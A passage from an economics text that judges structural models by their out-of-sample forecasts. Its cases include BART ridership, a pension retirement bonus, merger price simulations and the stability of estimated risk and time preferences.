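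Researchers also decide whether a prediction was close enough, and often know the trial's result before they build the model. Economists had published estimates of Progresa's effects by 2000, before Todd and Wolpin finished their paper. Todd and Wolpin did not use the treatment families' later choices in estimation, but readers have to trust that what the two already knew did not influence their model. A researcher could remove this doubt by publishing her model's predictions before the trial begins, along with how large an error she would count as a failure.

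## Forecasts checked against later reforms and new products

Governments and firms change their rules far more often than they run trials. A researcher can estimate a model on data from before such a change, predict what people will do after it, and compare the prediction with what they actually do. But she has no control group, so the behaviour she observes also reflects everything else that changed at the same time.

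### A railway that nobody had used

In the early 1970s, engineers were building an electric railway around San Francisco called Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). The economist Daniel McFadden saw it as a test of whether a model of individual choice could forecast demand for a new form of transport. At the time, planners relied on gravity models, which predict the traffic between two districts from their sizes and the travel time between them. The official forecast, loosely based on a gravity model, was that BART would carry about 15% of journeys to work. *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden, 2002) reports that McFadden's team forecast 6.3% and that the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

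Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, explains how the test worked. The model was a logit model estimated from 771 workers surveyed before BART opened. Each way of getting to work has a score V, which depends on its cost, its travel time and the worker's circumstances, and a worker chooses option i with probability

exp(V_i) / Σ exp(V_j),

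where the sum runs over all the options open to her. The estimates imply, for example, that a worker would give up about 24 minutes' pay to avoid ten minutes of walking.

To predict the use of BART, Train gave it a score based on its own costs and travel times. He assumed that walking to a station was like walking to a bus stop in every respect the model did not measure, and that driving to a station was like driving to a bus. He then applied the model to a new sample of workers surveyed after BART had opened. The first two columns of figures give the results. For the last two, he removed walking to BART from the options and dropped the four workers who had actually done it. (All figures are percentages of workers, and rounding affects some totals.)

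| Way of getting to work | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, without walking to BART | Actual, without walking to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Carpool | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART, on foot to the station | 7.5 | 0.6 | | |
| BART, by bus to the station | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| BART, by car to the station | 3.9 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
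| BART in total | 12.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

McFadden's figures for all four forms of transport match the last two columns, so his 6.3% almost certainly comes from the second calculation. With all the options included, the model predicted nearly twice as many BART passengers as there were. Dropping the option that had failed was a reasonable way to locate the error, but nobody could have known which option to drop before BART opened. McFadden writes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport.

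Even the agreement in the last two columns is partly due to luck, because the sample was small. Four workers made up 0.63% of it, so it contained about 635 people, and the 6.2% figure has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points.

One possible cause of the large error was a well-known weakness of the logit model. Suppose a worker drives with a probability of two thirds and takes the bus with a probability of one third, and a railway opens that is exactly like the bus. We would expect it to take passengers mainly from the bus. But the logit model keeps the ratio between driving and taking the bus at two to one, so it predicts 50% for the car and 25% each for the bus and the railway, which raises public transport's share from 33% to 50%. Train tried two models without this property. They overpredicted the use of public transport by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the logit model,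 so this weakness explained at most part of the error.

Train found better evidence that something about walking to BART put people off. Many stations were surrounded by car parks, which might have made the walk unpleasant, but workers did not seem to mind a minute's walk to BART significantly more than a minute's walk to a bus. Whatever the cause, researchers could not have measured it before the railway opened, just as they cannot measure the stigma of a benefit nobody has been offered. Train also found that the walking times to bus stops in the later sample were probably too short, because they came from a plan for 1980 with many more bus routes. He called his conclusions tentative.

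The official forecast of 15% was even less accurate than the model's 12.3%. But beating the official forecast is a low standard, since McFadden says it partly reflected enthusiasm for the project.

### A bonus for leaving within the year

Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992), in *Three Models of Retirement*, studied a change that affected an existing choice, when to retire. A large American firm had a pension plan that encouraged employees to stay until 55 and then leave before 65. In 1982 it unexpectedly offered office workers aged 55 and over a bonus of 3 to 12 months' salary if they retired that year. Lumsdaine and her colleagues estimated several models on the departures of 993 men in 1980, and used them to predict how many of the 800 still there in 1982 would leave.

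In their option value model, a man of age t works out the value of retiring at each possible age r:

V(r) = Σ β^(s−t) Y_s^γ + Σ β^(s−t) (kB_s)^γ.

The first sum covers the years s before he retires, when he earns Y_s, and the second covers the years afterwards, when he receives a pension of B_s. (Each term is also multiplied by his chance of living that long.) The parameter k allows a dollar to be worth more to him when he doesn't have to work for it, and γ allows extra dollars to matter less as his income rises. He keeps working if the best later retirement date has a higher expected value than retiring now. The estimates were 1.48 for k, 0.61 for γ and 0.895 for the discount factor β.

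The dynamic programming model is the kind of dynamic discrete choice model used for Progresa. A man in this model knows that he can change his mind later. Suppose retiring now is worth 100 to him. If he works for another year, retiring then will be worth 98, and staying on will be worth either 80 or 116, with equal chances. He will learn which before he decides. Both later dates are worth 98 on average, so in the option value model he retires now. In the dynamic programming model, he expects to retire next year if staying on is worth 80 and to keep working if it is worth 116. Waiting is therefore worth 107, the average of 98 and 116, so he works for another year.

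They also tried ten versions of a probit, a standard statistical model. These versions related the probability of leaving to variables such as age, expected wages, the value of a man's pension and how much that value would change if he worked another year.

The table gives the percentage of men of each age who left, with predictions from the option value model and from one of two versions of the dynamic programming model:

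| Age | Left in 1981 | Left in 1982 | Option value prediction for 1982 | Dynamic programming prediction for 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 10.7 |
| 57 | 6.6 | 10.5 | 23.2 | 26.4 |
| 59 | 1.4 | 35.2 | 33.5 | 43.0 |
| 60 | 11.3 | 42.5 | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| 62 | 28.1 | 56.6 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| 64 | 36.7 | 71.4 | 44.5 | 62.2 |

Both models correctly predicted that the bonus would greatly increase departures. For men aged 59 and over, their predictions were mostly far more accurate than a forecast of no change from the previous year. For men aged 55 to 57, however, the no-change forecast would have been more accurate than either model's, because few men of that age took the bonus.

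Some of the probits fitted the 1980 data very well and then failed. Lumsdaine and colleagues calculated a chi-square statistic for each model, which summarizes the gaps between predicted and actual departures by age, so a lower number means a better fit:

| Model | 1980, used in estimation | 1982, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Option value | 53.5 | 37.5 |
| Dynamic programming, version in the table above | 38.2 | 33.5 |
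| Dynamic programming, normally distributed shocks | 40.7 | 25.0 |
| Probit with wages, pensions and their growth | 28.2 | 67.5 |
| Probit with age and a calculated option value | 35.5 | 108.2 |

The probit with the best fit in 1980 greatly overpredicted departures in 1982. Lumsdaine and colleagues attribute this to the model covering only one year ahead, whereas employees seem to consider all the dates on which they could retire. The probit with age predicted almost no response to the bonus, because its estimates captured the ages at which men left but very little about their reasons for leaving.

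It is less clear which of the two forward-looking models, option value or dynamic programming, predicted better. Lumsdaine and colleagues conclude that the option value model had some advantage in predicting the effect of the bonus, although their chi-square statistics favour dynamic programming. The differences are small, and the researchers found no sign that the extra complexity of dynamic programming brought it closer to how people decide.

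Models that predict the effects of one reform about equally well can still give different predictions for another. Lumsdaine and colleagues also simulated a rule under which Americans could no longer draw a state pension before 65. The rule cut the predicted retirement rate at age 62 by 17% in the option value model, by 34% in the first version of the dynamic programming model and by 15% in the second. The test on the bonus gives little reason to prefer any of these figures.

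Sylvester Schieber, a pensions consultant who commented on the study, said an employer also needs to know which workers will leave. Employers generally hope the least productive workers will take a bonus for leaving, but he said it often attracts the best, who can easily find other jobs. A model can predict the number of departures accurately and still be wrong about who goes. He also noted that the records showed when men left the firm, not whether they had retired, and that the models ignored health insurance for early retirees.

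### Forecasting later careers

Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin published a test in 1997 that did not involve a change of policy. They estimated a dynamic model of occupational choice using data on American men aged 16 to 26, then forecast the occupations of men of about the same generation at ages 27 to 44. Todd and Wolpin's paper on Progresa reports that the structural model forecast white-collar employment better than a non-structural model did, but forecast blue-collar employment less well. A version of the structural model that assumed men ignored the future produced forecasts that were not credible.

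The failure of that version is some evidence that men think ahead when they choose an occupation. In other respects the test is weak, because occupations change steadily with age and both kinds of model allow for this. If the share of men in white-collar jobs rises every year from age 20 to 26, for instance, a model with no economics in it will predict a further rise at 27 and will probably be right. Todd and Wolpin say such data may not distinguish finely between models. They consider forecasting the response to the pension bonus arguably a more convincing test than checking a model's fit to the data used to estimate it, because the bonus was a large change in the rules.

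In 2007, Keane and Wolpin suggested another approach that doesn't require waiting for a reform. American states used to pay very different welfare benefits, so a researcher can estimate a model of women's decisions about work, welfare and family using data from some states, then use it to predict behaviour in a state with a different system. Keane and Wolpin held out Texas, where benefits were low. A model that only describes how women behave under generous benefits should do badly there.

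But Texas was not chosen at random. Women there may have different tastes or face different job markets, so a model with the right preferences could still forecast their behaviour badly. A wrong model could also forecast well. If it exaggerates how strongly women respond to benefits, and Texans disapprove of welfare more than the model assumes, the two errors may offset each other.

### Boston's new school choice rules

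Economists rarely put their forecasts on record before a reform. Parag Pathak and Peng Shi did so in Boston, which in 2013 was considering several plans to change which public schools a family could apply to. They estimated models of how parents rank schools, used them to forecast the effects of the new rules, and then compared the forecasts with families' later applications.

A forecast of this kind requires a researcher to predict both who will apply and which schools they will choose. Suppose she expects 100 applicants who live near a certain school and 100 who live far away, and her model predicts that 60% of the first group and 20% of the second will rank it first. She forecasts 80 first choices. In fact, 150 applicants live near the school and 50 live far away, and 98 of them rank it first. If she had known who would apply, her model would have predicted 100. Her model of parents' choices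 was therefore almost right, and nearly all of her error came from her forecast of the number of applicants in each area.

Pathak and Shi similarly found that, in one of the two grades they studied, a simple rule of thumb forecast as well as the structural models. The structural models' errors came largely from wrong predictions about the applicants. When Pathak and Shi used the actual applicants' characteristics instead, the structural models did better than the rule of thumb.

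Parents' estimated preferences therefore seem to have been useful under the new rules, but the city could not have used the corrected forecasts because it had to decide before anyone applied. The BART and pension tests avoided this problem because Train applied his model to workers surveyed after the railway opened, and Lumsdaine and colleagues knew which men were still at the firm in 1982. Both tests make forecasting look easier than it is for a government.

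### When other things change too

Without a control group, a researcher can't tell how much of a forecast error is due to her model. The United States was in a deep recession in 1982. A man of 56 who needed another job after leaving the firm might have turned down the bonus for that reason, which could help explain why the models overpredicted departures at that age. Schieber mentioned an influence in the other direction: by offering a bonus, a firm tells its staff that business is going badly, which may persuade some of them to leave. If the firm had offered the bonus to half its employees at random, the recession would have affected both halves. (The bad news would have reached both halves too, so even a trial would not have measured its effect.)

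An accurate forecast is also weak evidence for a model if the change was small. If a city raises its bus fares by 1%, nearly any model will predict about the same number of passengers as before and will be nearly right. Researchers should therefore report how accurate a forecast of no change would have been. For the pension bonus, that forecast would have been far off, since departures roughly doubled, but the bonus was a single event. The predictions for different ages are not separate successes, because anything unusual about that firm or that year would have affected them all.

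### Choosing a fair rival

The statistical models in these tests were not always the best that a reduced-form researcher could have offered. In their Progresa paper, Todd and Wolpin name two cases in which she can extrapolate without a structural model. The policy may have varied in the past, as the American minimum wage has, so that she can estimate the effect of doubling it. Or something equivalent to the policy may have varied, as when Hidehiko Ichimura and Christopher Taber used existing differences in tuition fees to predict the effect of paying people to go to college. In both cases she has to assume that the relationship continues beyond the range she has observed. Todd and Wolpin also note that non-structural researchers, like structural ones, often tune their specifications.

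By this standard, comparing the structural forecasts with the pension probits was only partly fair. The men faced different pension incentives in 1980, but none had been offered a large bonus that would expire at the end of the year. Lumsdaine and colleagues mention that many firms had recently offered such bonuses. A reduced-form researcher would have asked those firms how many people left, then adjusted for the size of the bonus and the ages of the staff. Nobody compared the structural forecasts with an estimate of this kind, so the study leaves open whether a personnel manager with good records could have predicted departures as well.

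## Predicted and actual prices after mergers

Lumsdaine and colleagues could test their models on only one pension bonus, but firms merge every year, so economists have many more chances to compare forecasts with results. Competition authorities need forecasts before a merger because breaking up the company afterwards is very costly. Merger simulations calculate the new prices from buyers' estimated preferences. In 2010, Angrist and Pischke asked for evidence that these simulations predict well.

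### How a merger simulation works

Suppose two firms sell rival brands of orange juice. If firm i charges p_i and its rival charges p_j, firm i sells

q_i = 10 − 2p_i + p_j

cartons, and each carton costs 2 to make. A firm that raises its price by 1 loses two sales, one of them to its rival. Its profit is highest when its markup over cost equals half its sales, so both firms charge 4.67 and sell 5.33 cartons.

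A researcher can see these prices and sales but usually not the firms' costs. She first estimates demand from past changes in prices, which gives her the numbers in the equation. She then assumes that each firm sets its own price to maximize its own profit. If so, the markup must be half of 5.33, or 2.67, and the cost must be 2. To model the merger, she assumes that one owner sets both prices. That owner keeps half of the sales that either brand loses when its price rises, so it has more reason to raise both prices. At a common price p, each brand sells 10 − p cartons and earns (p − 2)(10 − p), which is highest when p is 6, so she predicts that prices will rise by 29%.

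The table shows how this forecast changes when she varies one part of the calculation at a time. All versions fit current prices and sales equally well.

| Change to the calculation | Predicted price | Rise from 4.67 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 29% |
| The merger cuts the unit cost to 1 | 5.50 | 18% |
| Only a quarter of lost sales go to the other brand | 5.11 | 10% |
| Logit demand with the same slopes at present prices | 5.73 | 23% |
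| Constant-elasticity demand with the same slopes at present prices | No limit | No limit |

The last row follows from the formula, although it looks absurd. At current prices, raising both prices by 1% lowers sales by only 0.875%. Buyers become more sensitive as prices rise if demand is a straight line, but if their sensitivity stays constant, the merged firm can always earn more by charging more.

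The forecast also depends on the researcher's assumption about conduct, meaning how the firms compete. Suppose the two firms have secretly agreed to charge 6, the price a single owner would choose, so a merger would not change the price. A researcher who thinks they compete will see sales of 4, infer a markup of 2 and a cost of 4, and wrongly predict that the merger will raise the price to 7.

Past changes in cost can help a researcher choose a demand formula. If both firms' costs had once risen by 0.3, their prices would have risen by 0.2 with straight-line demand and by 0.7 with constant-elasticity demand. Miller, Remer and colleagues (2016), in *Pass-Through and the Prediction of Merger Price Effects*, tested this on artificial markets with four kinds of demand. They used the response of prices to costs to infer the curvature of demand, and then approximated the effect of each merger.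 With perfect data on that response, the approximation was more accurate in 93% of cases than an ordinary simulation that used a wrong formula. With noisy data, using the response only to choose among formulas and then simulating the merger worked better.

### Measuring what the merger did

To find the actual effect of a merger, researchers have to estimate what prices would have been without it. They usually compare the merged firm's prices with those of a control group, as Hastings did with Californian petrol stations.

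The control group is often a set of rival products, and the merger may affect their prices too. When the merged firm charges more, its rivals can raise their own prices and lose fewer customers than they would have before. Suppose the merger raises the merged firm's prices by 10% and its rivals' by 4%. Comparing the two gives an effect of 6%, so a simulation that correctly predicted 10% looks wrong. But if the researcher ignores the rivals and compares only the merged firm's prices before and after, she will attribute to the merger any price increase caused by a general rise in costs.

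*Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, 2023) sometimes compares prices with those in American regions where the merging firms sold almost nothing. This control group avoids part of this problem, but it works less well if manufacturers set one price for the whole country.

Economists can also judge a merger without measuring prices. According to *A Sufficient Statistics Approach to Merger Evaluation* (Alfano, Carnehl and Stahl, 2026), a merger benefits consumers if and only if it raises the merging firms' combined revenue. In the juice example, revenue falls from 49.8 to 48 and consumers are worse off, as the rule implies. But whether the rule holds depends on the form of demand. If the merger had cut the cost of juice to zero, the firm would have charged 5 and revenue would have risen to 50, even though buyers would have paid more than before the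 merger.

### Motor oil, syrup and airlines

Weinberg and Hosken (2008), in *Using Mergers to Test a Model of Oligopoly*, studied two American mergers that seemed ideal for simulation because the products were old and familiar and there were few brands. In 1998 Pennzoil bought Quaker State, a rival brand of motor oil. In 1997 the owner of Mrs Butterworth breakfast syrup bought Log Cabin, which left two national syrup brands instead of three.

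They estimated three demand models from sales before each merger. In the Almost Ideal Demand System, each brand's share of spending depends on the logarithms of all the prices and of total spending. The others were a linear model like the one for juice and a logit model. The table compares their predictions with the actual changes, in per cent:

| Brand | Actual change | Actual change relative to store brands | Almost Ideal prediction | Linear prediction | Logit prediction |
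|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennzoil | 2.0 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Quaker State | 5.6 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Log Cabin | 2.7 | 1.4 | 23.5 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| Mrs Butterworth | −0.7 | −2.1 | 21.6 | 4.4 | 7.6 |

The Almost Ideal model predicted oil prices well and syrup prices very badly. The logit model predicted almost none of the rise in oil prices. All three models predicted a larger average price rise for syrup than for oil, but oil prices rose more. An authority that used the models to block mergers with predicted price rises above 5% would, in most versions, have blocked the harmless syrup merger and allowed the oil merger.

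These predictions come from ordinary regressions, which can be biased because shops may raise prices when demand is strong. Weinberg and Hosken also used prices in other cities as instruments, the standard remedy. For syrup, these prices were almost unrelated to local prices once the other variables were included. The Almost Ideal model then predicted that the price of Mrs Butterworth would fall by 235%, which is impossible, so a researcher would have no usable forecast.

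The logit model also requires an assumption about how much syrup people could buy. If the potential market is one serving per person a month, the model predicts that Log Cabin's price will rise by about 6%. If it is one serving a day, the predicted rise is 0.2%, because the model then implies that most customers who give up a brand will stop buying syrup altogether. The Almost Ideal predictions depend on a similar assumption about how sensitive total demand is to price. Log Cabin's predicted price rise is 23.5% with the least sensitive demand the study tried and 6.5% with the most sensitive.

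*Evidence on the Accuracy of Merger Simulations* (Weinberg and Hosken, 2013), the published version of the study, also concludes that the simulations overstated the effect of one merger and understated that of the other, although some came close.

Craig Peters had run a similar test on US airline mergers in 2006. Weinberg and Hosken report that each merger he studied raised fares by 7% to 30%. His predictions were wrong by an average of 11 percentage points with one demand model and 9 with another. He predicted the largest rise for the merger of Northwest and Republic, which had the smallest actual rise. Fares rose most after Continental took over People Express, though he had predicted one of the smallest rises for that merger.

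### Swedish painkillers

In 2009, Sweden's competition authority allowed GlaxoSmithKline to buy AstraZeneca's local painkiller business. The two firms were the only sellers of paracetamol in Sweden. *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, by Björnerstedt and Verboven, compares the merger's actual effects with a simulation they had made for the authority during its investigation. Their preferred model predicted that the merging firms' prices would rise by 34%.

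Prices rose by 42%, or by 35% relative to rival firms' prices. This is unusually strong evidence on merger simulation, because most of the evidence comes from forecasts that researchers calculated after the event. The size of the rise also makes it hard to attribute to other causes. Sweden was about to end the state's pharmacy monopoly, which could have affected prices, but the increase came within about a month of the merger and lasted throughout the two-year study.

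The forecasts for individual firms were less accurate. The model predicted a much larger rise for GlaxoSmithKline, the smaller seller, than for AstraZeneca. In theory, when a small brand's price rises, many of its customers switch to its large partner, so the merged firm loses little. But both firms' prices rose by about the same percentage. One rival also raised its prices more than predicted.

The authority approved the merger partly because it hoped new firms would enter the market once the pharmacy monopoly ended. It also cited the simulation as showing no significant price rise, but this was true of only one scenario, which assumed large cost savings.

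### A test on 101 mergers

These studies cover so few mergers that luck could explain much of the difference between them. The oil and syrup study, for example, compares only two mergers, so a random ranking would have had an even chance of being right.

The largest test so far is *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations*, a July 2026 working paper by Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues. They simulated 101 completed mergers between makers of packaged consumer goods and compared the predicted price changes with the actual ones. The predictions were typically too large, but simulation identified the mergers with large price changes better than two simpler methods that authorities use. The abstract, the only part open to non-subscribers, does not give the size of the errors or of simulation's advantage.

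One of the simpler methods is a structural presumption, a rule that treats a merger as suspect if it makes a market too concentrated. Authorities usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. The resulting index depends on how the authority defines the market. For Swedish painkillers, the merger raised it from about 3,200 to 3,870. For paracetamol alone, it rose from about 6,200 to 10,000, the highest possible value.

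The index also doesn't measure how closely two brands compete within a market. In the juice example, the predicted price rise was 29% if half of a brand's lost sales went to the other brand and 10% if only a quarter did. The market shares are the same in both cases, so a concentration rule would treat the two mergers alike.

The other method is to approximate the merger's effect without solving for new prices. A common starting point is to multiply the fraction of lost sales that goes to the partner's brand by the partner's markup. If half of the lost sales go to the other juice, this gives 1.33, the same as the simulated rise. If a quarter do, it gives 0.67, but the simulated rise is only 0.44. The approximation accounts for how closely the brands compete, but not for how much of the new incentive the merged firm will pass on to buyers as higher prices.

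A method can overpredict price rises and still rank mergers well. Suppose a simulation predicts rises of 4%, 10% and 20% for three mergers, and the actual rises are 1%, 4% and 9%. The forecasts are all too high, but they put the mergers in the right order. An authority that wants to stop rises above 5% would wrongly block the second merger if it took the forecasts literally. If it knew that forecasts were usually about twice the actual rises, it could halve them and block only the third.

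The 2026 results give more support for using simulation to choose which mergers to examine closely than for using it to estimate how much customers will pay. We can't infer from them how often an authority using it would be right, because a method can do better than concentration rules and still make many mistakes.

### The mergers that never happened

Researchers can observe post-merger prices only for mergers that the authorities did not block, so the mergers they study are likely to be less harmful on average than all the mergers that firms propose.

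In their earlier study, Bhattacharya and colleagues avoided one kind of selection by including every deal above $280 million between firms selling competing packaged goods, whether or not anyone had written about it. Their sample had 130 mergers, counting each type of product in a deal separately. In a later version, they estimated an average price effect of between −0.6% and 1.0%, but the effects varied widely. According to the 2024 version, prices rose by more than 5.3% in a quarter of the mergers and fell by more than 2.3% in another quarter.

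Bhattacharya and colleagues estimate that American authorities act as if they challenge mergers they expect to raise prices by more than about 5 or 6%. The sample contains only mergers that went ahead under this policy, in some cases after the firms had sold brands to satisfy the authorities. A small average effect in this sample therefore does not show that the authorities are strict enough, or that mergers are usually harmless.

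In *The Effect of Mergers on Consumer Prices*, Ashenfelter and Hosken instead picked five completed mergers because they had looked especially worrying, including the oil and syrup deals. Four of the five raised prices. Ashenfelter and Hosken regard their results as an upper bound on the likely effect of completed mergers, but blocked mergers could have raised prices by more.

Selection can also make a good simulation appear to overpredict. Suppose a simulation predicts a 10% price rise for each of ten proposed mergers. Five would raise prices by 15% and five by 5%, so the forecast is right on average. The competition authority reads the firms' internal documents, interviews their customers and blocks four of the five worst mergers. The remaining six raise prices by an average of 6.7%, so the simulation appears to overpredict. This may explain some of the overprediction in the 101 mergers.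 If so, an authority that scaled down its forecasts to match completed mergers would underestimate the harm from new proposals.

Firms also choose which mergers to propose. Suppose a merger may or may not bring market power worth 10 to the firms, and may or may not bring cost savings worth 10, with all four combinations equally common. If merging costs 8, firms will propose every merger that brings at least one benefit. All the proposed mergers without market power will then bring savings, but only half of those with market power will. Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson (2026), in *Proposed Mergers Where Efficiencies Are Needed Most Might Be the Least Likely*, show that this negative relationship between market power and savings among proposed mergers arises under very general conditions.

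A simulation that ignores cost savings predicts too large a price rise whenever a merger lowers costs. But the mergers with the largest predicted rises also tend to have the smallest savings, so they still rank near the top by actual price rise. This could help explain why such a simulation ranks mergers better than it predicts prices.

### What a wrong forecast reveals about preferences

A merger need not change what buyers want, so their preferences may well be policy-invariant even if the price forecast is wrong. Suppose the researcher predicts that juice will cost 6 after the merger, and it costs 5.50. The merger may have cut the unit cost to 1. Alternatively, she may have overestimated how readily buyers switch between the brands. If a price rise of 1 sends only 0.77 sales to the other brand, the merged firm will also charge 5.50. The managers of the two brands may also still compete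 to some extent, and the price is again 5.50 if each gives the other brand's profit 71% of the weight they give their own.

Sales after the merger can help her decide between these explanations. At the new price, each brand will sell 4.5 cartons if her demand estimates were right, or 4.3 if buyers switch less readily than she thought. To tell whether the cause was lower costs or competing managers, she needs data on costs or on how the firm sets prices.

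The Swedish study contains some evidence of this kind. Björnerstedt and Verboven predicted the merging firms' loss of market share fairly well. They failed to predict that one rival would also lose customers, which happened because it raised its prices more than expected. The estimates of buyers' preferences may therefore have been good, even though the model was wrong about how the rival would set its prices.

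The syrup forecast is harder to explain. When Weinberg and Hosken re-estimated demand from sales after the merger, the Almost Ideal model still predicted rises of 16 to 20%, so a change in preferences was not the main cause of the error. For that model to match the actual prices, costs would have had to fall by 22 to 24%. Breakfast syrup is mostly corn syrup with an artificial flavouring, and a merger could hardly have made these ingredients so much cheaper. Both estimates used the same formula for demand, so that formula could still be wrong. The syrup makers could also have been coordinating before the merger, like the juice firms that already charged 6, but the price changes alone are not enough to confirm this.

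Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg found clearer evidence about conduct in the American beer market. In 2008, the brewers Miller and Coors combined their American businesses in a joint venture. Soon afterwards, prices rose abruptly for their beers and for those of Anheuser-Busch, the market leader, which was not part of the deal. A rival has some reason to raise its prices after any merger, but in 2017 Miller and Weinberg rejected the hypothesis that independent price-setting could explain the increases. They estimated that prices were 6 to 8% higher than they would have been if the brewers had kept setting them independently. This inference would not hold if Anheuser-Busch's costs had jumped at the same time. If it is right, a simulation that assumed independent price-setting would have predicted too small a rise, even if it had used beer drinkers' exact preferences.

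Some economists are now trying to learn from data how firms compete, instead of assuming it. *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (2025) describes a method that uses machine learning to relax these assumptions but keeps the economic model, in which supply and demand jointly determine prices. The method needs detailed market data, and even detailed data from before the joint venture would have been little help in predicting coordination between the brewers if it began only afterwards.

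## Whether estimated preferences stay the same across settings and policy regimes

A forecast of behaviour after a reform or merger depends on many assumptions, so when it fails, researchers can rarely tell whether people's preferences have changed. They can test this more directly by estimating the same parameter in two periods, places or kinds of decision and comparing the results.

Suppose a researcher estimates women's average taste for time at home at 200 in one survey and at 150 in another ten years later. Women may have come to care less about being at home, or the second survey may have reached different women, for instance fewer with small children. The first figure may have included the cost of a childminder, which later fell, as in the earlier childcare example. Or the samples may have been small and the difference due to chance. Only the first explanation involves a change in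 tastes, but a change in who is surveyed or in an omitted cost can make a prediction just as inaccurate. If the difference is only noise, the researcher can pool the two surveys to get a better estimate.

### Measuring the same people again

Following the same people over time removes the differences between people but leaves the noise. If a measurement is a person's true taste plus an independent error, and tastes never change, two measurements have a correlation of

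Var(taste) / [Var(taste) + Var(error)].

If errors vary as much as tastes do, the correlation between two measurements is only 0.5, even when tastes stay the same. A researcher can allow for this by repeating the measurement after a week, when tastes have hardly had time to change. If the correlation is 0.5 after a week and 0.4 after ten years, the correlation between true tastes ten years apart is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

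In 2025, Alexandra Bagaïni, Rui Mata and colleagues pooled 358 measures of risk-taking from 33 panel surveys with more than half a million respondents. People's reports of how willing they are to take risks, and of how often they do, were more stable over time than their behaviour in tasks such as choosing between gambles. Different measures also agreed poorly with each other. This is a problem for structural researchers, who usually estimate risk aversion from choices, although a few choices may be a noisy measure of a stable taste.

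Over two years, Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger measured patience by offering about 1,400 people a choice between real money sooner and more money later. In their 2015 paper, they report that the average estimates of discounting did not change between the years. Some individuals' choices did change, but not in ways related to changes in their income, employment or family. A government could therefore use the average with some confidence to forecast total saving, but not to predict whether a particular person will save.

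Experience may also change tastes. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found in 2011 that Americans who had lived through poor stock market returns were less willing to take financial risks and held fewer shares. They also expected lower future returns, so a researcher who saw only their investments could not tell how much of the difference came from risk aversion rather than pessimism.

### Insuring a car and a home

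Levon Barseghyan, Jeffrey Prince and Joshua Teitelbaum compared the deductibles that the same American households chose for their car and home insurance. A deductible is the part of each claim that the household pays itself. Suppose a household has a 5% chance of making a claim on each policy in a year. Cutting either deductible from $500 to $250 saves it $12.50 a year on average. If it pays $25 for this cut on its home policy but refuses to pay $15 for the same cut on its car policy, no single degree of risk aversion can explain both choices.

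Barseghyan and his colleagues (2011) estimated how likely each household was to claim and worked out which levels of risk aversion would explain each choice. They rejected the hypothesis that risk aversion was the same for both kinds of insurance. Many households seemed more risk-averse about their homes. But the calculation assumes that households know their true chances of making a claim. A family that overestimates the risk of burglary will look more risk-averse about its home than it is.

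In 2012, Liran Einav, Amy Finkelstein and colleagues asked the less demanding question of whether people who take more risk than their colleagues in one decision also take more in others. They studied employees of the aluminium company Alcoa, who made five choices about insurance and one about how to invest their retirement savings. Employees who bought more of one kind of insurance tended to buy more of the others, and these choices predicted each other better than detailed demographic information did. The link between insurance and investment choices was considerably weaker. In a simple model, up to 30% of employees behaved consistently across all six choices.

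The two studies are compatible because people can keep the same ranking while their levels of risk aversion change. In this invented example, each household would pay 30% less to protect its car than to protect its home against the same loss:

| | Household A | Household B | Household C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most it would pay for a lower home deductible | $20 | $30 | $40 |
| Most it would pay for a lower car deductible | $14 | $21 | $28 |

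An insurer that knows only the home figures can correctly predict that C is the most likely to buy extra cover for its car. But if the insurer charges $25, it will expect both B and C to buy, when only C will. A stable ranking is enough for the insurer to choose whom to approach, but to set a price it needs to know how much each would pay for car cover.

### Preferences that people construct when asked

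Some psychologists think there is often no fixed preference to estimate. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a choice between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, such as an 80% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $80. Many people preferred the likely prize but demanded a higher price to sell the unlikely one. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked a question, and that the form of the question affects the answer. If so, a parameter estimated from selling prices may predict choices poorly, even for the same person on the same day.

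One reply is that a richer model can make an unstable parameter stable again. Barseghyan and Teitelbaum later worked with Francesca Molinari and Ted O'Donoghue to estimate a model in which households may treat small probabilities as larger than they are. Suppose a household treats a 5% chance as 10% and a 20% chance as 22%, and otherwise cares only about the average loss. It will pay up to $25 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $250, which is twice the average loss, but at most $55 to avoid a 20% chance of losing the same amount, which is only a tenth more than the average loss. An economist who leaves out the distortion will infer two different degrees of risk aversion from one set of preferences. In a 2016 paper, Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum found that a single set of preferences that allows for such distortion could explain most households' choices across three types of insurance.

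This helps answer the psychologists' objection, but a model with enough free parameters can fit almost any two choices. The richer model therefore needs a holdout test, as does the bargaining explanation for the unstable food-demand estimates in Mexico.

### Small and large responses to pay

The elasticity of labour supply is the percentage change in hours worked when pay after tax rises by 1%. Studies of individual workers usually find small elasticities, but many models of the whole economy can reproduce the large swings in employment over the business cycle only if the elasticity is large. In 2011, Raj Chetty, Adam Guren and colleagues judged that the individual evidence supported an elasticity of about 0.75 for total hours when the change in pay is temporary, while macroeconomists often assumed more than 2.

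Economists define this elasticity in different ways. Some measure only the hours of people with jobs, and others include people who start or stop working. Some study temporary pay rises, like the one for the Zurich messengers, and others study permanent ones. But estimates can differ even when the definition is the same, because changing one's hours takes effort.

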